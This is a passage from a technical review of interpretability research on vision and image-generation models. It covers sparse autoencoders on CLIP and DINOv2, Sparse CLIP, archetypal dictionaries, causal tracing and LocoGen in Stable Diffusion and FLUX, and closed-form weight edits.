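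In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features are useful inputs for a new classifier. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either a model's original output vector or its SAE features, and tested the classifiers on five image sets. For CLIP, the SAE features did better than the original vector on ImageNet's validation set (81.9% against 79.7%) and newly collected photographs (72.5% against 70.2%), and slightly better on sketches. The SAE features did worse on deliberately difficult photographs (39.6% against 42.1%) and artistic renditions (55.8% against 57.5%). For the convolutional ResNet, the original vector did better on all five sets.

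CLIP's largest gains were on ordinary photographs similar to those used to train the SAE, although Olson and colleagues emphasize the gains on unfamiliar images. They suggest that training the SAE on ImageNet first may have made the classes easier to learn. They also say that more tuning might have improved the classifiers that used the original vectors.

Older methods of finding a sparse dictionary may reconstruct CLIP's vectors at least as well as SAEs. *Finding monosemantic subspaces and human-compatible interpretations in vision transformers through sparse coding* uses a version of K-SVD, which alternates between choosing a few dictionary entries and their coefficients for each vector and updating the entries. An SAE calculates the coefficients in a single pass. K-SVD recovered about two thirds of the signal in CLIP's vectors, compared with one sixth for the baseline SAE. That SAE was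 probably weak, since Pach and colleagues' SAEs explained as much of the variance as K-SVD recovered, though on different images.

### Building sparsity into CLIP

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found that most features of SAEs trained on CLIP's output space respond only to images or only to text, even though the space contains both. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) calls this a "split dictionary" and describes a method for training SAEs to activate similar sets of features for images and texts with the same meaning.

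Qin and colleagues made CLIP's own output sparse instead of training a separate SAE. Their model, Sparse CLIP, widens the output vector 72-fold, from 768 entries to 55,296, and passes it through a ReLU. They trained it with CLIP's usual loss on 2.2 billion images and captions, without a sparsity penalty.

The loss itself encourages sparsity once entries can't be negative. Training lowers the similarity of mismatched images and captions. In ordinary CLIP, positive and negative products can cancel, so two vectors can be perpendicular even if all their entries are active. Non-negative products can't cancel, so the dot product is zero only when no entry is active in both vectors, as with (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0). A picture of a cat therefore has to share some features with its own caption but few with a caption about dogs.

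In smaller trials, the ReLU reduced accuracy unless the researchers also widened the output. It worked better than an explicit sparsity penalty or a Top-K rule. The ReLU reduced the number of active features gradually, whereas the other two methods cut it sharply from the start of training.

The full-size model came in two versions, with about 390 and 280 active features per image on a sample of web photographs. The less sparse version averaged 75.6% on six image-classification tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, but scored almost a point lower than the ordinary CLIP on ImageNet itself. When matching pictures with captions, its top-ranked image was correct 43.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary CLIP and 41.8% for the sparser version. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse vectors mainly represent a picture's main subject, whereas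 captions often mention several things.

Most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both images and text, so the researchers could name a feature by finding the words that activate it most. Most features already responded to both after 1% of training, but their meanings could still change. One feature responded to footballers in general at first and to Lionel Messi by the end. Another responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham.

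To compare interpretability, Qin and colleagues measured the average similarity of the images that activate each feature. On ImageNet, the sparser version scored 0.559, a Prisma SAE scored 0.519 and random pairs of images scored 0.485. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of building in sparsity, because Sparse CLIP is a ViT-L-14 and the Prisma SAE was trained on the smaller ViT-B-32. A better comparison would use an SAE trained on the study's baseline, an ordinary ViT-L-14. Sparse CLIP's wider output also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and the researchers don't know how much of the accuracy comes from the extra parameters.

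Only the final vector in Sparse CLIP is sparse. The residual stream that produces it is as dense as in any other vision transformer, so explaining how the model computes a "Messi" feature would still require an SAE or another method for the earlier layers.

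## A dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINOv2

Unlike CLIP, DINOv2 learns from images alone. Meta trained it with two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. Each copy turns its output into scores over 128,000 learned prototypes, and the student learns to match the teacher's scores for another view of the same picture. The student also learns to match the teacher's scores for patches hidden from the student, using a second set of 128,000 prototypes. Another term in the loss spreads the representations apart, because the two copies could otherwise match by giving every image the same output.

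A linear layer trained on DINOv2's output can still classify objects, segment images or estimate depth. To find out what such layers use, Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on DINOv2's output tokens for 1.4 million ImageNet images (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025). Each image has 261 tokens: one for each of its 256 patches, the CLS token, and four extra tokens called registers. The SAE's dictionary has 32,000 features, each a vector of 768 dimensions. It explains more than 88% of the variance with eight features active per token, whereas some SAEs for CLIP had hundreds active per patch.

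### Why two runs give different dictionaries

If a researcher trains an ordinary SAE twice on the same activations and changes only the random seed, the two dictionaries can differ a great deal. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by pairing each entry $\mathbf f_i$ of one dictionary with a different entry of the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

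$$\text{Stability}=\max_{\pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf f_i\cdot\mathbf f'_{\pi(i)}$$

| Dictionaries of 2,000 entries for DINOv2 | Stability | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.71 | 83.9 |
| Top-K SAE | 0.54 | 89.5 |
| Convex matrix factorization, an older method | 0.93 | 55.5 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3 |

As a first approximation, the researchers take a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts survive a rerun and half are new. The Top-K SAE's average of 0.54 would also result if every entry had rotated by 57 degrees between runs, instead of half being replaced.

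The cause is that many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well. An SAE's entries can point anywhere in activation space, including places where no real activation lies, so the random starting values help determine which dictionary training arrives at. An archetypal SAE narrows the choice by making every entry a weighted average of real activations:

$$\mathbf f_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf c_j,\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

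The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the points $\mathbf c_j$. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those points as its corners. Using every activation would take too much computation, so the $\mathbf c_j$ are the centres of clusters of activations. The large DINOv2 dictionary uses 128,000 centres. The relaxed version in the table lets each entry move slightly outside the hull, because cluster centres don't reach the extremes of the data.

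Some of the added stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, each entry starts as one of the cluster centres, so runs that share their centres start from the same dictionary.

Two runs can also agree on the wrong entries, so the researchers made collages of four objects and tested whether each object got its own feature. On DINOv2, relaxed archetypal SAEs detected the objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for Top-K SAEs. The objects came from sets of 9 to 20, so a detector that never fired would be right 56% to 80% of the time. Against that baseline, the Top-K SAEs did poorly, and the archetypal ones recovered much more of what was in the pictures.

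### What each task uses

The reconstruction is a sum of features and the task layers are linear, so a feature with activation $z_i$ contributes $z_i\,(\mathbf f_i\cdot\mathbf w)$ to an output with weights $\mathbf w$. Fel and colleagues averaged this contribution over many tokens to rank the features for each task. The contribution measures how much a feature matters to the layer, but not what the feature represents.

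Classification used more of the dictionary than segmentation or depth estimation, probably because its layer has many more outputs. The top 100 features for each task resembled one another more than random features did. Some of that resemblance comes from how the features were selected, since features that align with the same few output directions tend to align with each other.

For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts. To see what drives them, they ran the model on 8,000 copies of a picture with random parts masked and calculated the feature's average activation when each part was visible. Although the feature was active on the background, the animal affected it most, and it vanished when the animal was removed. A heatmap of where the feature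 fires would therefore give the false impression that the classifier relies on scenery.

Fel and colleagues interpret this as a learned negation, meaning that the object is in the picture but not at this patch. The masking experiment supports the claim that the feature depends on the object being in the picture better than the claim that it encodes the object's absence from the patch. Attention can spread information about the rabbit to every patch, as Ghiasi and colleagues found in the last layer of an ordinary classifier. On the rabbit, features for ears and fur may already supply that information, and an SAE limited to about eight features per token would then leave out the general feature. In that case, the feature would be inactive on the rabbit because of the SAE's sparsity, not because DINOv2 had learned negation.

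For segmentation, the top 50 features all fire along the edges of objects, whether an animal's ear, a tower or a sea urchin. Their dictionary entries also form a tight cluster. This evidence comes from activation maps and geometry, and there is no masking test like the one for the "Elsewhere" concepts.

The depth features got a more thorough test. The researchers altered pictures in five ways (local median filtering, overall blur, high-pass filtering, edge enhancement and geometric warping) and recorded how the 100 most important features responded. Three families emerged:

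- Perspective features respond to converging lines and are sensitive to warping and high-pass filtering.
- Shadow features respond to gradients of light and are sensitive mainly to median filtering.
- Texture features respond to changes between fine and coarse detail, and are sensitive to blur and median filtering.

These match cues that people can use to judge depth with one eye. The boundaries are loose because many features had mixed profiles and median filtering removes fine texture as well as shadows.

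Hundreds of features fire only on the registers. They respond to properties of the whole image, such as motion blur, lighting style or distortion from a wide-angle lens. Only one feature fires exclusively on the CLS token, and it fires for every image, so it probably just marks the token as CLS.

### The linear representation hypothesis and its strains

SAEs rest on an assumption about how networks store information. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector of *d* dimensions is a sum over a dictionary of *c* directions of length 1, with

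$$\mathbf x=\sum_{i=1}^{c}z_i\,\mathbf f_i,\qquad c\gg d,\qquad |\mathbf f_i\cdot\mathbf f_j|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for } i\ne j,\qquad \#\{i:z_i\ne 0\}\le k\ll c$$

The conditions are that there are far more features than dimensions, any two features are nearly perpendicular, and only a few are active at once. Fel and colleagues chose the number of features (*c* = 32,000) and the number active at once (*k* = 8), so the dictionary can't confirm the first and third conditions. It can show whether the directions are nearly perpendicular and whether each feature is active only occasionally.

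The SAE's dictionary entries are often not perpendicular to one another. For comparison, the researchers computed a near-ideal arrangement of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, in which no two had a cosine similarity above 0.066. The SAE's entries overlapped more than these directions, and more than random ones. They were also concentrated in relatively few dimensions.

Much of this could come from the archetypal constraint. In the earlier stability tests on DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE had a coherence (the largest overlap between two entries) of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for a Top-K SAE. Its stable rank, a measure of how many dimensions the entries spread over, was 6, compared with 142 for the Top-K SAE. *Archetypal SAE* counts this as useful structure. But because the method produces clustered dictionaries, those dictionaries are poor evidence that DINOv2's own features are clustered.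 Even the Top-K SAE's coherence of 0.73 is far from the 0 of perpendicular entries, so the strict condition fails with either method.

Some pairs of entries, such as those for white and black shirts, point in almost exactly opposite directions. This violates the condition as written, but an SAE should produce such pairs if the model has a single direction running from black to white. The SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs one entry for each end.

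Position is harder to describe with sparse features. Three features, for the left, right and bottom of the image, are active across the whole dataset. A linear classifier can identify a token's exact position almost perfectly until about layer 8. After that, the position information shrinks to roughly a plane, as if the model kept only a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

The last observation, made without an SAE, is that the patch tokens within one image lie close to a low-dimensional, connected surface. They change gradually from one patch to the next, even after the researchers remove the position information. This fits a continuous geometry, but we would also expect it from sparse directions, because neighbouring patches of fur, for example, share most of their features.

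### Sums of mixtures

As an alternative, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It divides a large set of archetypes, or landmark points $\mathbf a_j$, into groups $T_g$. A token uses a few of the groups, *S*, and takes a weighted average within each:

$$\mathbf x=\sum_{g\in S}\ \sum_{j\in T_g}z_j\,\mathbf a_j,\qquad z_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j\in T_g}z_j=1$$

Suppose one group contains the animals rabbit (4, 0, 0) and cat (0, 4, 0), and another contains the positions left (0, 0, 0) and right (0, 0, 2). A token that is three quarters rabbit, one quarter cat and halfway across the picture is

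$$[0.75\,(4,0,0)+0.25\,(0,4,0)]+[0.5\,(0,0,0)+0.5\,(0,0,2)]=(3,1,1)$$

In this example, more rabbit means less cat, and the most rabbit-like token at this position is (4, 0, 1). If "rabbit" were a direction, one could keep adding it without limit. The researchers suggest that these constraints could explain why steering often stops working, or backfires, when someone pushes a feature too far.

Attention produces this kind of geometry. A head's attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average of the vectors it reads and lies in their convex hull. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, which gives a sum of hulls, known as a Minkowski sum. The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish the full hypothesis. The hypothesis requires one set of archetypes for all images, but the vectors a head reads, and therefore the corners of the hull, change with every image.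 The proof also doesn't account for what the MLPs and earlier layers write to the residual stream.

The three empirical tests are weak, and Fel and colleagues call them preliminary. In the first, a straight line between two tokens soon leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. The path is almost guaranteed to stay close because it consists of real tokens. In the second, about ten archetypes per image reconstruct that image's tokens as well as the SAE does, but the archetypes are fitted to a single image, while the SAE has to work for all of ImageNet. In the third, archetypes fall into groups that are active together, a pattern that many other geometries would also produce.

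Even if the hypothesis is true, researchers can't identify the groups from the activations of one layer alone. For example, a regular hexagon is both a sum of two triangles and a sum of three line segments, so its shape doesn't determine which pieces were added to make it. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers would also need the attention weights and earlier layers.

### Shorter descriptions of DINOv3

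Block-sparse featurizers, which give each dictionary entry several directions, test the weaker claim that a concept occupies a few dimensions, without assuming that it has corners. In June 2026, Fel and colleagues trained 288 of these featurizers on the last layer of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and compared them with SAEs by description length, which is the number of bits needed to record an activation to a fixed accuracy. This includes the bits needed to record which blocks are active, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself.

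Blocks can save bits on the first item. With 4,096 blocks of three directions each, identifying eight active blocks takes about 81 bits. For an SAE with the same 12,288 directions, identifying 24 active features takes about 247 bits. This calculation treats every combination of 24 features as equally likely. If SAE features fire in predictable groups, a more efficient code would narrow the gap.

To set the accuracy, the researchers degraded DINOv3's activations until its performance suffered. Classification and segmentation held up until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance, but depth estimation held up only until about 10%. At the 20% level, the version with perpendicular directions in each block gave shorter descriptions than an SAE with the same number of entries and active entries, at every size and sparsity tested. The best block size was two to four dimensions for this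 version and one to three for a version with fewer constraints. A one-dimensional block is an SAE feature with a sign. The researchers trust the direction of the effect more than the exact numbers, because the minima were shallow.

They then measured how many dimensions a block uses when it has more than it needs. The average stable rank levelled off near three, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. But effective rank, which gives more weight to minor directions, was about ten of the 16 for two of the three versions. "Two to four dimensions" therefore accounts for most of the variation in a block, but not all of it. A block could also hold two or three separate features that tend to occur together.

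Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than SAE features did, but the test favoured blocks. The researchers used the class labels to choose the best direction within each block, while an SAE feature has only one direction.

A more direct test used twelve computer-generated objects lit by a moving sun. On all twelve, one block's activation followed the true brightness as the sun moved, and another's followed the amount of cast shadow. This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from the object. It is weaker evidence for manifolds, since a single direction is enough to represent one quantity such as brightness.

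### The case for keeping SAEs

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which shares many authors with the block-sparse work, partly defends SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve whatever geometry they have, so the problem lies in how its features divide up that geometry.

On this view, a dictionary can be unstable without being wrong. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with entries at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a second run has entries at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Both cover the circle equally well, but their stability is 0.71. Anchoring the entries to data would make the two sets match, but neither would be more correct as a result.

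Researchers can also regroup the features afterwards by modelling which ones tend to fire together or exclude each other. When the same paper tried this on artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. The authors warn that the method is unreliable in real networks, where one feature can respond to parts of several manifolds. They also describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real representations meet the mathematical definition.

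The DINOv3 results are a moderately strong reason to prefer small groups of directions for continuous properties such as orientation. They give little support to archetypes in particular, and they don't undermine simpler uses of SAEs, such as finding a graffiti feature and switching it off. A fairer test would group an SAE's features by how they fire, then compare the description length of those groups with that of blocks trained on the same activations.

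## Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion and its successors

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to investigate where GPT-style language models store facts. After they corrupted a factual prompt, restoring the MLP activations in the middle layers recovered the right answer, so they concluded that the models store such facts there.

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) looked for similar sites in Stable Diffusion and found only one in the text encoder but many in the U-Net. Later studies found different sites, partly because they used other models and partly because they changed the method.

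### Three runs for one prompt

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CLIP text encoder with 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP. Its U-Net has 70 layers. The cross-attention layers pass information from the encoded prompt to each image position, and the self-attention layers pass information between image positions. The remaining layers (MLPs and convolutional units called ResNet blocks) process the image without using the prompt.

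For the prompt "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the clean run produces an airplane with Van Gogh's brushwork. For the corrupted run, Basu and colleagues add random noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", and the style disappears. The restored run keeps the noise but overwrites one layer's activations with those saved from the clean run. Since the U-Net runs once per denoising step, they repeat the replacement at every step, using the clean run's activations from that step.

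They score each image by CLIP-Score, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the original caption. The indirect effect of layer *i* is

$$\left|\,\text{CLIPScore}(\text{restored}_i,\ \text{caption})-\text{CLIPScore}(\text{corrupted},\ \text{caption})\,\right|$$

The second term is the same for every layer, so the researchers rank layers by the first term alone. Suppose the corrupted image scores 0.20, and restoring one layer raises the score to 0.29 while restoring another raises it to 0.21. The first layer probably counts as causal and the second doesn't. To set the cutoff, people judged restored images for ten prompts per attribute, and the researchers took the lowest average score among the layers that passed. A layer is therefore called causal when its restored image crosses a threshold, and the label doesn't measure how much of the style the layer accounts for.

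The main experiment used 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions. Basu and colleagues left out captions about viewpoint and number because Stable Diffusion often gets these wrong even in the clean run.

### Many sites in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

Causal layers were spread throughout the U-Net, most densely in the upsampling half, and they differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layer in the middle of the network was causal for actions only. Most other cross-attention layers were not causal, which surprised the researchers because the prompt enters the U-Net through these layers.

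They also restored a single ResNet block while replacing the whole caption with noise in every later cross-attention layer. This still brought back the right object, so the block's activations evidently contain enough of the picture by that point that the model can do without the caption.

The text encoder's only causal site for all four attributes was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in this example). Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder, had the same site. Like GPT-style models, the text encoder has a narrow site, but it is in the first attention layer instead of the middle MLPs. Basu and colleagues built an editing method, DiffQuickFix, on this finding.

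Basu and colleagues used the same kind of noise that Zhang and Nanda found could exaggerate a peak in GPT-2 XL. They did not repeat the experiment with another artist's name in place of the noise, so it is unclear how much the finding of a single site depends on the type of corruption.

### Newer models lack the single site

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues applied causal tracing to more models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024). They did not find the single text-encoder site in SDXL, which combines two CLIP-style encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. They concluded that a single site arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself.

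The two exceptions may have different causes. In SDXL, restoring one encoder may not be enough while the other still receives a corrupted name. In T5, every token can attend to every other, so information about "Van Gogh" can spread to later words in the prompt. In CLIP's text encoder, tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so the last token of a name is the first that can combine information from the whole name.

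The U-Nets also differed. About 5% of SDXL's layers were causal, a much smaller share than in the earlier Stable Diffusion models, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layers.

### LocoGen

Basu and colleagues replaced causal tracing with a method called LocoGen. All cross-attention layers in a U-Net normally receive the same encoded prompt, which they turn into keys (used to compute the attention weights) and values (the content that attention copies). LocoGen gives a different prompt to a few neighbouring layers. For example, most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while two receive "a painting". If the house loses its Van Gogh style, those two layers control the style.

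For a window of *m* layers starting at layer *j*, LocoGen averages the score over *N* prompts $T_i$ and chooses

$$j^*=\arg\min_j\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}\left(T_i,\ \text{image}_i^{(j)}\right)$$

where $\text{image}_i^{(j)}$ is the picture made with the altered window. A low score means that the image no longer matches the original prompt. For facts, the method compares the image with the substituted prompt instead and picks the highest score. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so there are 15 neighbouring pairs to test instead of 120 possible pairs. The cost is that LocoGen can't find an attribute controlled by two distant layers.

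The selected windows were two to five layers wide. The table gives the first layer of each.

| Model (number of cross-attention layers) | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (16) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney (16) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (16) | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL (70) | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd (22) | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | varies by prompt | 6 for the British monarch, 12 for the US president |

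Five people rated 132 pairs of images from the first four models on a five-point scale. The attribute changed in 93% of cases, counting any rating above 1 as a change. Only 38% of style ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 87% for facts, so intervening on the chosen layers often weakens a style without removing it.

OpenJourney is a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on images from another generator, Midjourney. Because its causal sites match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues suggest that the location of these sites depends more on architecture than on training data. This is weak evidence, since fine-tuning starts from weights in which the sites are already established and is unlikely to move them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net to version 1.5 but was trained separately with a different text encoder, and its sites for objects and facts are in different places. Training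 one architecture twice from scratch would be a much better test.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal tracing and LocoGen give different results even for the same model. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, causal tracing locates style in the first self-attention layer, while LocoGen locates it in cross-attention layers near the middle. Basu and colleagues explain that causal tracing measures an indirect effect and LocoGen a direct one.

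Suppose a cross-attention layer reads "Van Gogh" from the prompt and adds brushstrokes, and the next ResNet block passes the result on. In causal tracing, restoring the output of either layer brings the brushstrokes back, so both look causal. In LocoGen, giving the cross-attention layer a different prompt removes the brushstrokes. LocoGen can't select the ResNet block because that block receives no prompt.

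The first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so at the first denoising step it has no information about the prompt. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, its activations at that step are identical in both. At later steps, it processes a partly denoised image that already contains some of Van Gogh's style, which cross-attention layers added at earlier steps. Restoring its clean activations at every step therefore copies parts of the clean image into the corrupted run. Recovering the style this way shows that the layer carries information about style, but it doesn't show that the layer's weights store that information.

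Causal tracing tests whether a layer is sufficient, whereas LocoGen tests whether it is necessary. If several cross-attention layers have to work together to produce a style, LocoGen may therefore detect their role when causal tracing does not. This could be why so few of these layers looked causal in 2023. Conversely, if a layer has a backup outside LocoGen's window, causal tracing would detect its role but LocoGen would not.

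"Direct" has a narrower meaning in LocoGen than in the work on CLIP's attention heads, where a direct contribution skips all later layers. In LocoGen, only the change to the layers' text input is direct, and the altered layers still affect the picture through every later layer and denoising step.

LocoGen also finds where information from the prompt enters the image, which may not be where the model stores it. To locate the model's knowledge of who the US president is, Basu and colleagues give most layers the prompt "the President of the United States" and a few layers "Joe Biden". If the image shows Biden, those few layers control whose face the model draws. But the substituted prompt already names Biden, so the experiment doesn't show that those layers store who the president is.

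### Joint attention and written words

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, use a transformer instead of a U-Net. They also replace cross-attention with joint attention, in which text and image tokens attend to one another and each layer updates both. A middle layer is trained on text vectors that earlier layers have already changed, so LocoGen can't simply insert a freshly encoded prompt there.

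Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, solve this with ordinary activation patching. They run the model on a second prompt, save the keys and values that each layer computes from the text tokens, and copy one layer's set into the run on the first prompt. They prompt for images containing written words, such as a sign with the word "summer" on it, so character-recognition software can score the result without CLIP.

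Three of SDXL's 70 layers controlled the writing in its images, as did one of DeepFloyd's 22 and one of Stable Diffusion 3's 24. These layers contain less than 1% of each model's parameters. So DeepFloyd has a consistent site for writing, although Basu and colleagues found that its sites for style and facts varied by prompt.

Patching the layer gives far from complete control over the written word. In Stable Diffusion 3, it lowered the F1 score (where 1 is a perfect match) for character overlap with the original word from 0.54 to 0.27, but raised the score for the new word only from 0.23 to 0.33. The layer does seem specific to writing, because when the second prompt also described a different scene, the picture still matched the original scene far better (a CLIP similarity of 0.68, against 0.45 for the new one).

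### Locating knowledge in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied FLUX and two other transformer-based generators, PixArt-α and SANA. Instead of testing every block, they rank blocks by how much the words of interest write into the image. The contribution of text token *j* to image token *i* is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\left\|\sum_h a^h_{ij}\,\mathbf v^h_j W^h_o\right\|_2$$

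where $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention that image token *i* pays to text token *j* in head *h*, and $\mathbf v^h_j W^h_o$ is what the head would write if it paid attention to that token alone. They average this over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, select the *K* highest-ranked blocks, and give those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman".

In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, altering four was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style typically required altering six to eight blocks. Van Gogh's required about 12, or 43% of the model, which is too much to call his style localized. In FLUX, altering two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, while knowledge of animals was spread across more blocks. Knowledge was most concentrated in SANA.

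The formula measures the size of a token's contribution but not whether later blocks use it, so a large contribution doesn't guarantee a large effect. Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with a search over every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The ranking achieved about 85% of the best run's reduction in style, with about 1/28 of the computation.

*SplitFlux* (2025) reports, for FLUX only, a sharp division between the blocks that control content and those that control style. The experiment gave a second prompt to a range of blocks and checked whether that prompt's content and style appeared in the image.

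| FLUX blocks given the second prompt | Content appears | Style appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |

The first 19 blocks process text and image tokens with separate weights before the remaining blocks merge the two streams. *TexTailor* (2026) found that disabling the text did the most damage in the early blocks, although this table shows little effect from swapping prompts there. The two results are compatible if the early blocks do general processing of the text that works with any prompt, while later blocks determine which object and style appear. Disabling the text would then prevent the general processing that still happens when prompts are swapped.

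These divisions don't carry over from one model to another. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) weakened one component of the activations in individual blocks and found that each block tended to affect particular attributes, but the pattern differed between FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Details the prompt leaves open

Every method so far traces something that the prompt names. For "a photo of a person", the model must also determine the person's age and gender, but the prompt contains no word for either that could be corrupted or swapped.

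Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated images from such prompts, labelled them with a classifier, and trained probes to predict the label from each layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes did better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. The researchers then steered the model towards a balanced mix of men and women. Without steering, the distance from the target proportions was 0.56. Steering after cross-attention reduced it to 0.37, and steering after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to 0.09. This makes sense because the prompt doesn't specify gender, so the outcome has to develop from the noise as different parts of the image become consistent with each other.

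Zaleska and colleagues also argue that prompt swaps miss this process because a model handles explicit instructions differently from details the prompt leaves open. They found that probes could distinguish activations for "a photo of a man" from those for "a photo of a person" that happened to show a man, with 62% accuracy. But the two prompts contain different text, so some difference is inevitable. Steering directions learned from explicit prompts also balanced gender just as well as those learned from open ones, though they changed the images more. The two processes probably share many mechanisms.

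### Ranking 1,375 components

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, divide Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium more finely, into 1,375 components such as MLPs and the separate text and image contributions of each attention head. They train a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the generator's activations partway through denoising. For a pair of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", they use attribution patching to estimate how much each component moves the language model's answer from one colour to the other. This estimate therefore doesn't require a finished image or gradients through the remaining denoising steps.

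To check the ranking, they swapped the top components' outputs between the two runs at every denoising step, then used another model to assess whether the attribute had changed.

| Components swapped | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 56% | 65% | 81% | 86% |
| Random | 8% | 9% | 9% | 13% |

On average across five attributes, about 2% of the components are usually enough to change an attribute. Several MLPs in early blocks, especially the one in the first block, ranked highly for every attribute. The other high-ranking components varied by attribute.

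This only superficially resembles the finding that GPT-style models store facts in MLPs, because the first block's MLP works on the partly denoised image, much like the first self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Swapping its output at every step may therefore largely copy over the other image. Yamamoto and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. As denoising proceeds, attention to text accounts for less of the score and the top four components account for more, which suggests that the model relies less on the prompt and more on the image it has already formed.

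## Editing image generators with a formula

If a few layers control Van Gogh's style, changing their weights should remove the style for every prompt. A company might want to edit a model because an artist asks it to remove their style, or because the model still draws a former president when prompted for the current one. Retraining the whole model takes a lot of compute, and fine-tuning takes many small training steps. A closed-form edit calculates the new weights directly with linear algebra.

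Researchers published five methods of this kind for image generators in 2023 and 2024. The methods apply closely related formulas to different layers, and only two use causal tracing or LocoGen to choose those layers. Comparing them therefore helps show whether locating knowledge makes it easier to edit.

### The least-squares edit

Suppose a matrix $W_0$ turns a text vector $\mathbf c$ into the output $W_0\mathbf c$. To change the outputs for some vectors $\mathbf c_i$ to new values $\mathbf v_i$, one looks for the matrix *W* that minimises

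$$\sum_i\|W\mathbf c_i-\mathbf v_i\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2$$

To remove Van Gogh's style, $\mathbf c$ could be the vector for "Van Gogh" and $\mathbf v$ the output that $W_0$ currently gives for "painting". The first term measures how far the new outputs are from the desired ones. The second adds up the squared changes to all the matrix's entries, and the constant λ sets its weight. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *W* is zero:

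$$\sum_i(W\mathbf c_i-\mathbf v_i)\,\mathbf c_i^{\top}+\lambda(W-W_0)=0$$

Collecting the terms that contain *W* gives

$$W=\Big(\lambda W_0+\sum_i\mathbf v_i\mathbf c_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i\mathbf c_i\mathbf c_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists for any positive λ, and the loss has no other minimum.

In two dimensions, let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Take $\mathbf c=(1,0)$, $\mathbf v=(0,1)$ and λ = 0.1. Then

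$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\1&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited prompt (1, 0) now maps to about (0.09, 0.91), close to its target. The perpendicular prompt (0, 1) still maps to itself. But a related prompt, (0.6, 0.8), now maps to about (0.05, 1.35), although the edit wasn't meant to change it.

For a single edit, the formula gives the output for any vector $\mathbf x$ as

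$$W\mathbf x=W_0\mathbf x+\frac{\mathbf c\cdot\mathbf x}{\lambda+\|\mathbf c\|^2}\,(\mathbf v-W_0\mathbf c)$$
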